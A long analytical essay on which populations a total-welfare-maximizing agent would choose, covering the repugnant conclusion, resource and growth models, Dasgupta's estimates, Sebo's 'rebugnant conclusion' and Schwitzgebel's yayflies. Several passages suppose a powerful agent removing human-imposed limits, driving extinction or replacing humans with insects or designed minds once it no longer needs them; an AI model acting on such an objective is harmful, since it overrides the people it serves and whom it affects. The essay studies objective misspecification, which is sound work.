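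Each person's existence can use up time as well as goods. One reader of the essay imagines that everyone consumes resources during an early childhood that has no moral value. If every later year is equally good, the agent should keep a few people alive for as long as possible, so that fewer resources go to childhoods. If later years add less and less welfare, the total is highest when people die at a certain age and make way for others. If the childhood lasts five years and welfare is the square root of the number of years after it, the best plan gives each person five more years. An agent that could set the length of lives might then avoid Z and still do something that almost everyone would find appalling.

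### Accepting the conclusion without choosing such a world

Objectives other than total welfare also imply the repugnant conclusion. Armstrong, in *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, rejects total utilitarianism mainly because of the repugnant conclusion, but argues that the conclusion is less troubling when a view reaches it through mere addition and levelling. Such a view ranks some enormous, drab world Y above an excellent world X. But the resources needed for Y could instead support X′, a world with slightly more people than X who are just as happy, and the view may rank X′ above Y. It will rank some still larger drab world above X′, but may again rank a happy world that uses the same resources higher. If this holds at every level of resources, the best available world is always a happy one.

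Armstrong shows that accepting the repugnant conclusion need not commit an agent to choosing a world like Z. His example is a rule that multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of population size. This can work even if welfare is the square root of resources, so that doubling someone's happiness takes four times the resources. Under the same conditions, the total rule favours dividing the resources among as many beings as possible. For example, four units could support one being at a welfare of 2 or four beings at 1, and the four have the higher total. Armstrong's argument therefore doesn't defend the total rule when beings need few resources to exist.

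Schmidt (2020), in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses the same distinction between having resources and using them well to explain why Z seems worse than A. Schmidt adapts an example from Parfit in which a stranger is about to lose both arms. Someone could save both in two minutes, but saves one and uses the second minute to trim their nails. That is a horrible thing to do. But if there are only enough medical supplies for one arm, saving one is the best choice available. An option can therefore be repugnant only because a better one is available.

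On this account, World Z is like saving one arm. It has far more resources than A but spreads them among far too many people. Schmidt adds two worlds for comparison. A− has Z's population but only A's resources, and Z+ has A's population and all of Z's resources. A− is clearly worse than A, so adding people without adding resources can be bad. Z+ is clearly better than Z. Schmidt concludes that people rightly sense that Z uses its resources terribly, but wrongly infer that it is worse than A, which never had those resources.

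The ln *c* function gives these worlds definite numbers:

| World | People | Resources | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Z | 2,400 | 2,424 | 0.01 | 24 |
| A− | 2,400 | 100 | −3.2 | −7,627 |
| Z+ | 10 | 2,424 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Highest total from Z's resources | 892 | 2,424 | 1 | 892 |

Z has slightly more total welfare than A but needs 24 times the resources. As the population grows from A's ten people, the resources needed to match A's total first fall, reaching about 63 units at 23 people, because A's people are well past the point where resources do the most good. Beyond 23, each additional person increases the resources needed, and 90 people would need about 116 units.

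Schmidt's explanation depends on the explicit assumption that even a barely good life takes a substantial amount of resources. This is reasonable for people, who starve with nothing, but it fails for beings whose welfare is the square root of their resources. Ten of them sharing 100 units equally have a total welfare of 31.6, while a million sharing the same 100 units have a total of 10,000. This Z has more total welfare than A, and there are no additional resources for anyone to have overlooked.

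Waste may be part of why Z seems bad, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Schmidt pictures the people in Z as often hungry and badly housed, so it is natural to think that their resources should go to fewer of them. Parfit's muzak-and-potatoes lives, however, are dull but not deprived. Suppose that the people in Z cannot enjoy anything better, and that nobody else could use what they have. Then there is no Z+ to make Z look wasteful, and if Schmidt is right, Z should stop seeming worse than A. Some people's reactions might change, but probably not those of someone who thinks that no number of dull lives could make up for the loss of excellent ones.

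A total-welfare maximizer also does not follow what Schmidt calls the More of Both intuition, that a world with more resources should normally have both more people and better lives. Schmidt uses this intuition to argue that someone can accept the repugnant conclusion and still never choose Z. In the formula *R* × *u*(*c*)/*c*, the amount of resources only multiplies the result, so it doesn't change the best share per person, and all extra resources go into extra people. In the logarithmic case, the agent creates 37 people with 100 units and 892 people with 2,424 units, both at a welfare of about 1 per person.

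In *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, Cordoba and Liu (2022) find a similar pattern in a model of altruistic families with fixed resources. A benevolent planner's best long-run population grows in proportion to the resources, while each person's consumption stays the same. More of Both may be a sound intuition, but relying on it requires a population objective other than total welfare. Armstrong shows that an objective can favour happier lives and still imply the repugnant conclusion.

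### Whether limited resources change the ranking

Several readers of *Logarithms and total utilitarianism* replied that it did not address the repugnant conclusion, which does not depend on anyone being able to produce Z by dividing up a fixed supply. One reader added that a moral view that is wrong about hypothetical cases is probably wrong about some real ones too.

Most of this is correct, and Schmidt agrees that the ranking of A and Z should not depend on whether either is feasible. The addition and levelling premises are not about resources, so they could all be true even if resources were too limited to produce Z. De la Croix and Doepke take the same view. They accept that total utilitarianism need not lead to impoverishment, but think that if the repugnant conclusion is unacceptable, its mere possibility counts against the theory.

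The ranking can also affect choices, because an agent cannot always redistribute resources freely. Schmidt compares Z to a gift certificate for a restaurant one would never pay to visit. It may be worth using even though the same money would be better spent elsewhere. Similarly, an agent might have to choose between ten excellent lives at home and a distant territory that can support thousands of people but can never give them more than a barely good life. If A and Z in the table were its only options, a total-welfare maximizer would choose Z. Agents with the kind of view Armstrong describes might do the same if the territory were large enough. His argument that they would always end up with a happy world assumes that they can use Z's resources for something else.

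An agent that maximizes expected total welfare would also give up a guaranteed A for a one-in-ten chance of a world ten times as large as Z, even if the other nine-in-ten chance were of a world with nobody in it. The larger world has a total of about 239, so the gamble has an expected total of about 23.9, slightly more than A's 23.

Even when the agent can divide its resources freely and each person needs many resources just to exist, it makes a smaller version of the trade that people object to in Z. On the logarithmic function, any population from 11 to 72 has a higher total welfare than A's ten people on the same 100 units. At 72, each person's welfare is 0.33 instead of 2.3. The agent would choose 37 people, each with a welfare of about 1. Someone who thinks that extra lives cannot make up for a large loss of quality has a reason to object to that choice, though far fewer people would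 call it repugnant.

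## What it selects when a larger population produces more

When beings can work, a larger population produces more resources. A fixed supply is the special case in which a newcomer produces nothing. *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality* (Atkinson, 2012) gives the general condition, known as the Sidgwick–Meade rule. Adding a person raises total welfare if that person's own welfare is greater than the welfare others lose by supplying what the newcomer consumes beyond what they produce.

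Suppose *N* beings together have *N* + √*N* units of resources, shared equally, and each being's welfare is ln *c*, where *c* is the number of units it consumes, so that subsistence is one unit. A hundred beings then have 1.1 units each, which gives each a welfare of about 0.095 and a total of 9.5. One more being would consume 1.1 units and produce about 1.05. The others would lose about 0.045 in total welfare, roughly half of what the newcomer gains. The same is true at every larger population size. As the population grows, total welfare rises without limit and each being's welfare approaches zero. Ten thousand beings have a total of 99.5 and a welfare of 0.01 each, and a million have a total of 999.5 and a welfare of 0.001 each.

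With a fixed 100 units, the need to supply every being with a whole unit limited the population to 37. If each being can just about produce that unit itself, this need no longer limits the population.

However, the example's result depends on each being's work yielding exactly its subsistence. The next table keeps the logarithmic welfare function and the stock of 100 units, but varies how much each being's work adds to the stock.

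| Each being produces | Best population | Units each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 2.7 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 2.2 | 0.77 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 173 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 646 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 87 |
| 1 | no limit | falls towards 1 | falls towards 0 | rises towards 100 |
| 2 | no limit | falls towards 2 | falls towards 0.69 | no limit |

While each being produces less than it needs to subsist, raising productivity makes lives worse, because the agent uses the gain to add more beings. Above the subsistence level, the best population is unlimited, but welfare is no longer close to zero. If each being produced 100 units, for example, nobody's welfare would fall below 4.6. Under these assumptions, the agent therefore selects something like Z only if each being produces roughly what it needs to subsist.

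Production can also rise faster than population. Maskin points out that a larger group can specialize, at least until natural resources run short. Over that range extra people make everyone better off, so the average and total rules both favour a larger population. The average rule selects the population at which output per person peaks, and the total rule selects a much larger one. Atkinson mentions the opposite possibility, a future in which machines do the conventional work. An additional person would then contribute less, and the best population would be smaller.

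### Edgeworth's planner

Economists have treated population as something to optimize since at least 1879, when Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, looked for the distribution of goods and labour, and the quality and number of people, that would give "the greatest possible happiness". He measured happiness by adding up pleasure across people and over time.

Edgeworth asked how badly off the worst-off class would be at the optimum. On an isolated island where nature supplies a fixed amount, their happiness is above zero, because it has to make up for what others lose when they use resources. If people produce things, the last people admitted must have positive happiness if they produce less than they consume, but their happiness can be negative if they produce more. For example, suppose a worker has a welfare of −1, would hardly benefit from extra goods, and produces four units more than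 they consume. If each unit adds 0.5 to other people's welfare, keeping this worker in the population raises the total by 1.

That is arguably worse than Z, where every life is at least worth living. Edgeworth admitted that such an optimum might in theory lie below zero, but he doubted that anyone could reach it, because misery among the lower classes causes political instability. The population would grow to whatever limit politics imposed, but an agent with nothing to fear from unrest would not face that limit.

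Edgeworth also let people differ in their capacity for happiness and assumed that children inherit this capacity. Total happiness is then greatest when everyone above a certain capacity has as many children as possible and everyone below it has none. This is a corner solution, though Edgeworth suggested softening the rule in practice.

In 1925 Edgeworth conjectured that the total rule leads to a larger population and a lower standard of living than the average rule. Marsiglio reports in *Reassessing Edgeworth's Conjecture when Population Dynamics is Stochastic* that later work confirmed this for models without economic growth. In models with economic growth, economists have found results both for and against the conjecture.

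### Growth models and the sign of welfare

*Optimal Population Size and Endogenous Growth* (Palivos and Yip, 1993) reverses Edgeworth's conjecture. In its model, the total rule leads to a smaller population and faster economic growth than the average rule.

Boucekkine and Fabbri (2010), in *Assessing the Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion within a canonical endogenous growth set-up*, which they published in final form in 2013, study a planner who chooses how fast the population grows and how much each person consumes. The planner maximizes the sum, over all future time, of

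*e*^(−*ρt*) × *N*^*γ* × *c*^(1−*σ*)/(1−*σ*).

Here *N* is the population, *c* is consumption per head and *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The parameter *γ* runs from 0, which gives the average rule, to 1, which gives the total rule. The parameter *σ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Its inverse, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, measures how readily consumption at one time can replace consumption at another. Most estimates put this elasticity below 1, which means *σ* is above 1, although Marsiglio notes that economists still dispute the figure.

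Consumption comes out of capital, which here includes skills and natural resources as well as machines. Each unit of capital yields *A* a year. Before consumption, capital per head grows at the rate *A* − *μ*(*n*), where *n* is the population growth rate and *μ*(*n*) is the dilution from sharing capital with newcomers. The best plan keeps *n* constant at the value that maximizes *γn*/(1−*σ*) + *A* − *μ*(*n*). Boucekkine and Fabbri say that the economy meets the repugnant conclusion if, under this plan, the population grows while consumption per head falls, provided the discounted sum stays finite.

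Under the usual assumption of linear dilution, each percentage point of population growth lowers growth in capital per head by the same amount. The expression is then linear in *n*, so the planner always chooses an extreme value of *n*. If *σ* is below 1 and dilution is mild, the planner chooses the fastest possible population growth, and the repugnant outcome can occur. For example, population grows and consumption per head falls, both by 2 per cent a year, under the total rule with *σ* = 0.5, one-for-one dilution, a 3 per cent yield, a 4 per cent discount rate and population growth capped at 2 per cent.

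If *σ* is above 1, as most estimates suggest, the outcome never occurs under linear dilution. Instead, the planner shrinks the population as fast as deaths allow, because every life lowers total welfare. When *σ* is 2, for example, each person's welfare is −1/*c*, which is negative however rich they are. Ten people consuming 100 units each have a total welfare of −0.1, and twenty such people have −0.2.

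Economists can use this formula safely when the population is fixed, since adding a constant to everyone's welfare changes no choice. When the population can change, the constant matters a great deal. With 1 − 1/*c*, the same ten people have a total welfare of 9.9 and the twenty have 19.8. De la Croix and Doepke object that assigning zero utility to the unborn is arbitrary. Zero has a definite meaning if it marks a neutral life, but the formula must then be set so that a neutral life scores zero.

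Boucekkine and Fabbri trace the Palivos–Yip reversal to the same threshold at *σ* = 1. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that a total-welfare maximizer would choose fewer and richer people if their lives are worth living. It does show what could go wrong if a powerful agent were given the standard formula. Boucekkine and Fabbri's planner controls births but not deaths. In the linear model with *σ* above 1, an agent that controlled both would have no reason to stop short of extinction.

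### When population growth helps at first

Boucekkine and Fabbri also consider nonlinear dilution, where population growth first helps the economy and then, beyond some rate, harms it. In this case, the planner may want a growing population even when *σ* is above 1, and consumption per head falls if the planner is impatient enough or capital wears out quickly enough.

Moving towards the average rule can make it more likely that consumption per head falls as the population grows. In an invented example, *σ* = 2, dilution is 100*n*² − 4*n* + *b*, the yield *A* equals *b*, and the discount rate is 4.5 per cent. Under the total rule, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and consumption per head rises by just under 0.4 per cent. Under the average rule, the population grows by 2 per cent and consumption per head falls by 0.25 per cent. The total rule slows population growth because it counts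 each life as negative. It also gives larger future generations more weight, so its planner saves more for them.

These examples do not show the average rule choosing Z. Consumption falls towards zero, but welfare of −1/*c* falls without limit rather than approaching zero from above. The result also depends on discounting, since no economy can satisfy Boucekkine and Fabbri's definition if *ρ* is zero and *σ* is above 1. Their planner lets later people become poor because it gives their welfare less weight, whereas an agent that simply adds up welfare would count a life in the year 3000 as fully as one now.

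Removing the discount rate creates another difficulty, because a sum over an endless future can be infinite. Nakano and Nishimura (2016), in *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon*, handle this by assuming that energy resources eventually run out, though innovation postpones the date. In their later work on dynasties, the planner can choose how long the line lasts, an option excluded from models that assume an endless population. Using a critical-level objective, they find that when productivity is low, ending the dynasty at some point is better than continuing with lives not worth living.

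### Large and poor, or small and rich

Partha Dasgupta, who posed the Genesis Problem, has done the most to quantify it. In *Birth and Death*, he notes that stronger aversion to inequality and risk lowers the best standard of living towards the zero of welfare. For example, suppose an agent chooses how many people to divide fixed resources among, and each person's welfare is ln *c*, where *c* is their share. If the agent maximizes the sum of people's welfare, each person has a welfare of 1. If it maximizes the sum of the square roots of their welfare instead, each has 0.5, and if it maximizes the sum of the tenth roots, each has 0.1.

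In Dasgupta's calibrated models of 2005 and 2019, large, poor populations are optimal under the total rule. Atkinson discusses a welfare function that Dasgupta used in 2005, *B* − *c*^(−*s*), where *B* and *s* are positive constants. With this function, a total-welfare maximizer dividing a fixed supply gives each being twice the subsistence level when *s* is 1, and less when *s* is higher.

Atkinson accepts that such functions favour very large populations, but denies that the total rule must always do so. For any population size, however small, some welfare function with non-increasing returns gives that size the highest total. Suppose that a being needs 10 units of resources to reach zero welfare. Its welfare then rises by 2.5 for each unit until it has 50 units, and by 0.1 for each unit after that. With 100 units to divide, the agent creates two beings with a welfare of 100 each. Three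 beings would have a total welfare of 175 instead of 200.

Smooth welfare functions can produce the same result without a kink. If welfare rises with *c*^0.9 and is zero at one unit, the best share is about 13 times subsistence. With *c*^0.99 it is about 105 times, which would leave 100 units supporting a single being. So a small, wealthy society is also compatible with the total rule, and Dasgupta's result depends on how steeply the benefits of consumption diminish. To tell which result applies to humans, we would need to know how welfare at twice the subsistence level compares with welfare at a hundred times that level, and no one has measured this well.

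Atkinson's illustration uses the logarithm of consumption and sets zero welfare at $1.25 a day, which was then the international line for extreme poverty. The consumption level that maximizes total welfare is $3.40 a day per person, less than a seventh of the world average at the time. If total consumption stayed fixed, the best population would be more than seven times the actual seven billion.

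Dasgupta's estimates of the best human population are far lower. Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?* gives the range in Dasgupta's 2019 book as 500 million to 5 billion, and a review essay, *Unravelling the 'P' Word*, reports about 3.5 billion from a chapter Dasgupta wrote with his daughter Aisha. Much of the difference comes from the objective, though environmental limits on production also contribute. Dasgupta favours a generation-relative view, on which people alive now may give less weight to those not yet born. This view leads to fewer people and higher living standards than the total rule does.

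### People, ideas and a finite planet

*Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (Ord, 2014) argues that discussions of population often count the costs of additional people and ignore the benefits. Newer work tries to weigh both on a finite planet. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) models a larger population as having to share the same land and minerals but also producing more ideas, which everyone can use at once.

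Eden and Kuruc estimate the cost of sharing natural resources among more people from the part of world income that goes to those resources. That part is below 5 per cent and has not trended upward over half a century in which the population doubled. If it were 5 per cent, a 10 per cent larger population would lower income per head by about half of one per cent, provided capital grew in proportion. Estimates of the gain from additional innovation are larger, so they conclude that a somewhat larger long-run population would probably make people richer on average. They criticize a 2021 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues for leaving out every way in which a larger population could raise incomes.

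Atkinson was less confident about innovation, citing a review that found inconsistent evidence on scale. Eden and Kuruc can draw on later estimates, but their conclusion is about population sizes close to those in the historical record. Within that range, the total and average rules may not conflict. Their model is not meant to show what happens at a thousand times the present population, a size that a total-welfare maximizer might well consider.

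### Greater technical freedom

For an agent with far better technology, the most doubtful assumption is that it would need people as workers. If machines could do the same work with fewer resources, the agent would not need new people to increase production. Atkinson's point about machines would then apply in full, and the agent would again be dividing a supply that does not grow with the population. Unlimited production is also unrealistic in the long run. Growth models with a constant yield on capital let output rise forever, but an agent in a finite region would eventually run out of matter and energy.

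Under the total rule, better technology does not in itself lead to better lives. In Córdoba and Liu's model, it has the same effect as more resources, and the planner uses the whole benefit of an invention to add people. An invention would have a different effect if it changed how consumption turns into welfare, for example by giving people with plenty something much better to enjoy.

Several of the limits in these models apply to human governments. Boucekkine and Fabbri cap population growth at a biological maximum, and Edgeworth relied on unrest to keep the poorest above misery. A more capable agent could move or remove such limits, which would change its choice wherever the optimum lies at the limit. The models also treat human needs as fixed. In the first table, people who each produce half a unit have a best population of 60 because subsistence is one unit. If the agent could redesign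 them to live on a quarter of a unit without making them less productive, each would produce twice what they need and the best population would have no limit.

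## When it can also choose the kind of mind: small animals and minimal minds

An agent that could redesign people to need less could also create other kinds of beings, and the calculation for fixed resources extends to this choice. If a life with welfare *w* takes *r* units of resources, then *R* units support *R*/*r* such lives, with a total welfare of *R* × *w*/*r*. The agent therefore finds the *r* that gives the highest *w*/*r* for each kind of being, then puts all its resources into the kind whose highest *w*/*r* is greatest.

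Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of resources. A person needs 100 units and has a welfare of 50, a small animal needs 1 unit and has a welfare of 0.6, and a giant mind needs all 1,000 units and has a welfare of 700. The agent could get a total welfare of 500 from ten people, 600 from a thousand animals or 700 from the giant mind, so it creates the giant mind. If it could raise each animal's welfare to 0.71, it would create a thousand animals instead. The size of the beings and the quality of their lives affect its choice only through the amount of welfare produced per unit of resources.

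*No Easy Eutopia* reaches the same result for any view on which achievable value grows in proportion to resources. On such a view, the best future repeats the single most efficient arrangement as often as possible. That arrangement might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The essay also argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. If so, an agent would gain a great deal by searching widely among possible minds rather than stopping at a familiar one.

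The agent might create more than one kind of being if more than one resource is scarce. Suppose it has 100 units each of energy and phosphorus. One kind of being needs one unit of energy and three of phosphorus, another needs the reverse, and both have a welfare of 1. The agent could create only 33 beings if they were all of one kind, but it could create 50 if it made 25 of each. It never needs more kinds than there are scarce resources.

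### How size affects the choice

Suppose that a being's welfare per day grows with its body mass *m* to the power *a*, and that its energy need grows with *m* to the power 3/4. The second assumption is a rule of thumb from biology and implies that large animals need less energy per kilogram than small ones. Welfare per unit of energy is then proportional to *m*^(*a* − 3/4). If *a* is below 3/4, this falls as mass rises, so the agent creates the smallest beings it can. If *a* is above 3/4, it creates the largest. An agent that could create mice, humans or whales would therefore choose mice or whales, unless *a* was exactly 3/4, in which case all three would tie.

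A 70-kilogram human has 70 million times the mass of a one-milligram ant, but on this scaling uses only as much energy as about 770,000 ants. The next table compares one human with the ants that the same energy would support. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the value of *a* or whether welfare follows such a simple formula.

| Exponent *a* | One ant's welfare (human = 1) | Total welfare of the ants (human = 1) |
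|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 770,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/8,400 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 1/310,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1/770,000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1/1,900,000 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1/70,000,000 | 0.011 |

If each ant has a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare, the ants together have 7.7 times as much as the human, and the agent chooses ants. If each has a millionth, they have 0.77 times as much, and it chooses the human.

Brain size does not settle which figure is closer. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, an essay on designing ethical systems for advanced AI, puts the number of synapses at about 10^14 in humans and 10^8 in ants. If welfare were proportional to synapses, an ant would have a millionth of a human's welfare, and ants would have slightly less total welfare than the humans the same energy could support. If it were proportional to neurons, of which a human has roughly 86 billion and an ant perhaps 250,000, the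 ants would have about twice as much. The energy figure is uncertain too. The essay puts an ant's resource needs at about a ten-millionth of a human's, and on that estimate ants would have ten times the total welfare even if each had only a millionth of a human's.

A being that lives twice as long enjoys twice as much welfare but also uses twice as much energy, and the agent can replace any being that dies. Short lives are therefore inefficient only if each new being takes a lot of resources to produce, as in the earlier example of people whose childhoods have no moral value.

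The formula also assumes that welfare shrinks smoothly as beings get smaller. If welfare starts from zero at some minimum mass, a minimal mind (the simplest system with any welfare) is a poor choice for the same reason that a life at subsistence is. The agent would use energy to sustain the whole mind and get almost no welfare from it. For example, suppose welfare is *m*^0.6 − 1, where *m* is mass in multiples of that minimum. Welfare per unit of energy is then highest when *m* is about 15, so the agent would choose small minds but not the smallest. It would choose minimal minds if even the simplest mind had substantial welfare for the energy it used.

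### Poor lives and small lives

The people in Parfit's Z have lives barely worth living because their lives are far below the best that people can have. An ant with a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare might be living the best life possible for an ant. The total rule treats a life in Z and the ant's life alike if their welfare is the same, but the objections to them are different.

Schmidt's complaint about waste does not apply to an ant that has everything it can use, because the ant is not deprived of anything it could have enjoyed. Someone might still object to a world of ants because it contains no music or friendship, or because nobody in it has a life as good as a human's can be.

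If the agent can choose among more kinds of beings, it may replace struggling people with beings that need very little to do well. It won't necessarily keep those beings at their best, since the last improvements to each life might take more resources than adding another life.

Reactions may also depend on which species has the low-welfare lives. Replacing Tännsjö's contented blue whales with ordinary people seems less terrible than replacing people with ants, even though in both cases many small amounts of welfare add up to more than a few large ones.

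### The rebugnant conclusion

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) works out what classical utilitarianism implies about small animals. Classical utilitarianism holds that only pleasure is good in itself, only pain is bad in itself, and the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Sebo also assumes that many kinds of beings might be sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain), and that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare. The rebugnant conclusion is that if we had to choose between creating humans and creating ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should create the ants, other things equal.

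Sebo's argument works even if ants are less happy than humans, provided there are enough of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, put the actual number of insects at about 10^19. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity is more than a thousand times humanity's.

Even if existing insects outweigh humanity in total welfare, an agent with spare resources should not necessarily create more of them. Their total could be larger because there are so many of them, even if each produces less welfare from its energy than a human does. In the energy comparison above, this is true of ants if each has a millionth of a human's welfare. An agent deciding what to create needs to know how much welfare each kind of animal produces per unit of energy, which can't be learned from counting the insects already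 alive.

Sebo extends the argument to beings that probably have no welfare. An agent that maximizes expected welfare multiplies *w*/*r* by the probability that the being is sentient, so it can favor beings with a tiny probability of sentience if they are numerous and need few resources. Sebo calls this Pascal's bugging, after Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward large enough to make up for the tiny chance of receiving it.

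Sebo's main candidates are nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, he says they are unlikely to be sentient but does not rule it out, partly because they pursue some stimuli and avoid others. If the 3/4 rule holds for a worm that weighs a thousandth of a milligram, the energy that supports one human would support about 136 million worms. The agent would then choose the worms even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of having a millionth of a human's welfare.

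This step relies on a rule for handling uncertainty as well as on the total rule. An agent could add up welfare but ignore very small probabilities, as Sebo notes, and beings very unlikely to be sentient would then not affect its choices. Ignoring small probabilities would not help humans if ants were known to be sentient and got more welfare from the same energy.

AI systems widen the choice further. Sebo compares populating space with happy biological beings, in space stations or on terraformed planets, to populating it with large solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds. The artificial minds could plausibly be far more numerous and have better lives. Sebo predicts that the best future population is probably either a much larger number of much smaller beings or a much smaller number of much larger ones. The size rule supports this prediction, because its optimum is at one end of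 the size range unless something like a minimum size for sentience rules that out.

Sebo also warns against treating human-sized beings as the normal case. A large human population would look like a repugnant conclusion to a few much larger beings, and like a collection of Utility Monsters to a multitude of much smaller ones. This warning is fair for anyone judging impartially which population is best, but it matters less for edge instantiation, which depends on what the people who wrote the objective intended. If they were picturing flourishing humans, a world of nematodes would surprise them whether or not it was better.

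### Practical obstacles and designed beings

Sebo accepts the repugnant conclusion in principle but thinks utilitarians may be able to avoid acting on it, at least for now. One reason is that wild insects may have negative welfare. Many small animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Suppose a pair of insects has 200 young, of which two survive to adulthood. If each early death means a welfare of −1 and each adult life a welfare of 50, the brood has a total of −98. Adding more such broods would lower total welfare, even though the adults have good lives.

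Another reason is tractability. People know much more about giving humans good lives than about giving insects good lives. Indirect effects also matter, because humanity's survival may be necessary for creating vast numbers of happy beings later.

Sebo's discussion of climate change shows how important this last reason is. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so warming might increase their number and, if their lives are good, total welfare. A utilitarian could still oppose warming because it might keep humanity from surviving long enough to spread welfare beyond Earth. This utilitarian would share the ordinary view that climate change is bad, but for the sake of a future that may contain very few humans.

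These obstacles look different if an agent can design the beings it creates. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a scientist has bred a gnat, the yayfly, for bliss. Yayflies are all female and reproduce without mating. The larvae eat kelp for several days, and each adult emerges carrying hundreds of eggs. It has no mouth and cannot look for food or avoid predators. It lays its eggs and flies towards the horizon in ecstasy for a few hours, then dies before the pleasure can wear off.

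The design doesn't fully remove Sebo's worry about early deaths. If each fly lays hundreds of eggs and the population stays the same size, then on average all but one of a mother's offspring must die before adulthood. Those deaths could be bad if the larvae are sentient. But an agent that could redesign a gnat's brain could presumably also make it lay one egg, or keep the larvae from feeling anything. The negative welfare of wild insects results from how they evolved, so it gives such an agent no reason to prefer humans.

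Tractability would also be less of a problem, since the agent would build beings whose needs it already understood. Indirect effects would protect humans only while the agent needed them. A human government considering a planet of insects has to ask who would look after it, but an agent that could do the work itself would not. Sebo also recommends that utilitarians respect rights and cultivate caring relationships in practice, because people who try to calculate every consequence make mistakes. An agent with better judgment would need that advice less, and a total-welfare objective would give it no reason to follow the advice for its own sake.

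Even a mind's designer may still be uncertain whether it feels anything, and how much. Schwitzgebel argues that this uncertainty need not prevent humans from being replaced. His calculation gives yayflies only a 0.1 per cent chance of being sentient. If they are, each gets a millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime. The resources that sustain one human for a day produce 100 million flies a day, and a human lives for 100,000 days. On these figures, the flies produced over one human lifetime have an expected total pleasure equal to that of 10,000 human lifetimes. Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand because of a multiplication error.

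The rate of production is too high if food is the limiting resource. Schwitzgebel chose it because 100 million flies weigh as much as one 100-kilogram person. But a person eats only a kilogram or two a day, which cannot become 100 kilograms of flies. A kilogram of flies a day, or a million flies, would give an expected total of 100 human lifetimes, so the flies' total would still be higher.

The pleasure assumption matters more. A millionth of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, so each fly gets as much pleasure as an average person does in 2.4 hours. Since an adult yayfly lives for only a few hours, it must feel about as much pleasure per hour as a human does. That may be possible for a creature designed for ecstasy, but it is a much bigger claim than "one millionth" suggests. If each fly felt a hundred-thousandth as much, the expected total from a million flies a day would be only a thousandth of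 the pleasure in a human lifetime.

In the novel, another character suggests skipping the biology by modelling a yayfly's consciousness on a computer and multiplying its pleasure by a trillion trillion trillion trillion. This seems too easy, because increasing a number in a program need not increase what the program feels, if it feels anything. An agent that mistook the number for the pleasure would be making a factual error, which is a different problem from having the wrong objective.

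Still, a less extravagant version might work. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines hedonium as resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and credits the term to Carl Shulman's 2012 essay on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. Knutsson points out that such comparisons leave out the cost and difficulty of making the hardware. A total-welfare maximizer would have to include that cost in *r*, although it would matter less the longer the hardware lasted.

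Designed beings resemble Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces more closely than Parfit's Z does. The novel calls the yayfly "the minimum viable platform for rapture", because its designer removed almost every ability that doesn't contribute to its joy. If welfare is just pleasure, then memory, curiosity and affection have no weight of their own. They are unconstrained variables in Russell's sense, and the agent keeps them only if they are an efficient way to produce pleasure.

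The total rule does not require welfare to be pleasure, however. If a good life also needs knowledge and friendship, a yayfly has very little welfare no matter how ecstatic it is. The agent would then look for the being that needs the fewest resources to have enough pleasure, knowledge and friendship, which could still be very unlike a human.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the principles

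Sebo would rather accept the repugnant conclusion than give up the principles that lead to it. He argues that because people favour their own species and have trouble grasping large numbers, they should expect some correct moral conclusions to seem implausible. Schwitzgebel instead invites readers who dislike the yayfly result to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post replied that even without utilitarianism, it is hard to avoid preferring the flies as long as pleasure is good for those who feel it and more welfare is always better. Those two premises don't imply that preference, because extra flies could make the world better by smaller and smaller amounts, or some human goods could be worth more than any number of flies. Still, the conclusion requires much less than the whole of utilitarianism.

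Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that certain widely held principles, together with recent developments in animal science and computing, imply a drastic reduction in the priority of human interests. One of them is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

They agree that Sebo's practical reasons make the conclusion look milder than it is. Those reasons depend on present circumstances, and Sebo expects them to weaken. The essay describes futures that Sebo's framework seems to allow, including one in which a modest human population maintains server farms that have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. That is an expected trillion blissful minds, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

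In their trolley example, a runaway trolley will kill either a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. If each ant has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, the colony has the capacity of ten humans. A total-welfare maximizer would save whichever side would lose more welfare by dying, which depends on how long and how well each would have lived as well as on capacity. If the ants had one year left and the neighbour had forty, and all of them lived equally well by their own standards, the ants would lose the equivalent of ten human years. The maximizer would then save the neighbour, but it would save the ants if the colony were five times as large.

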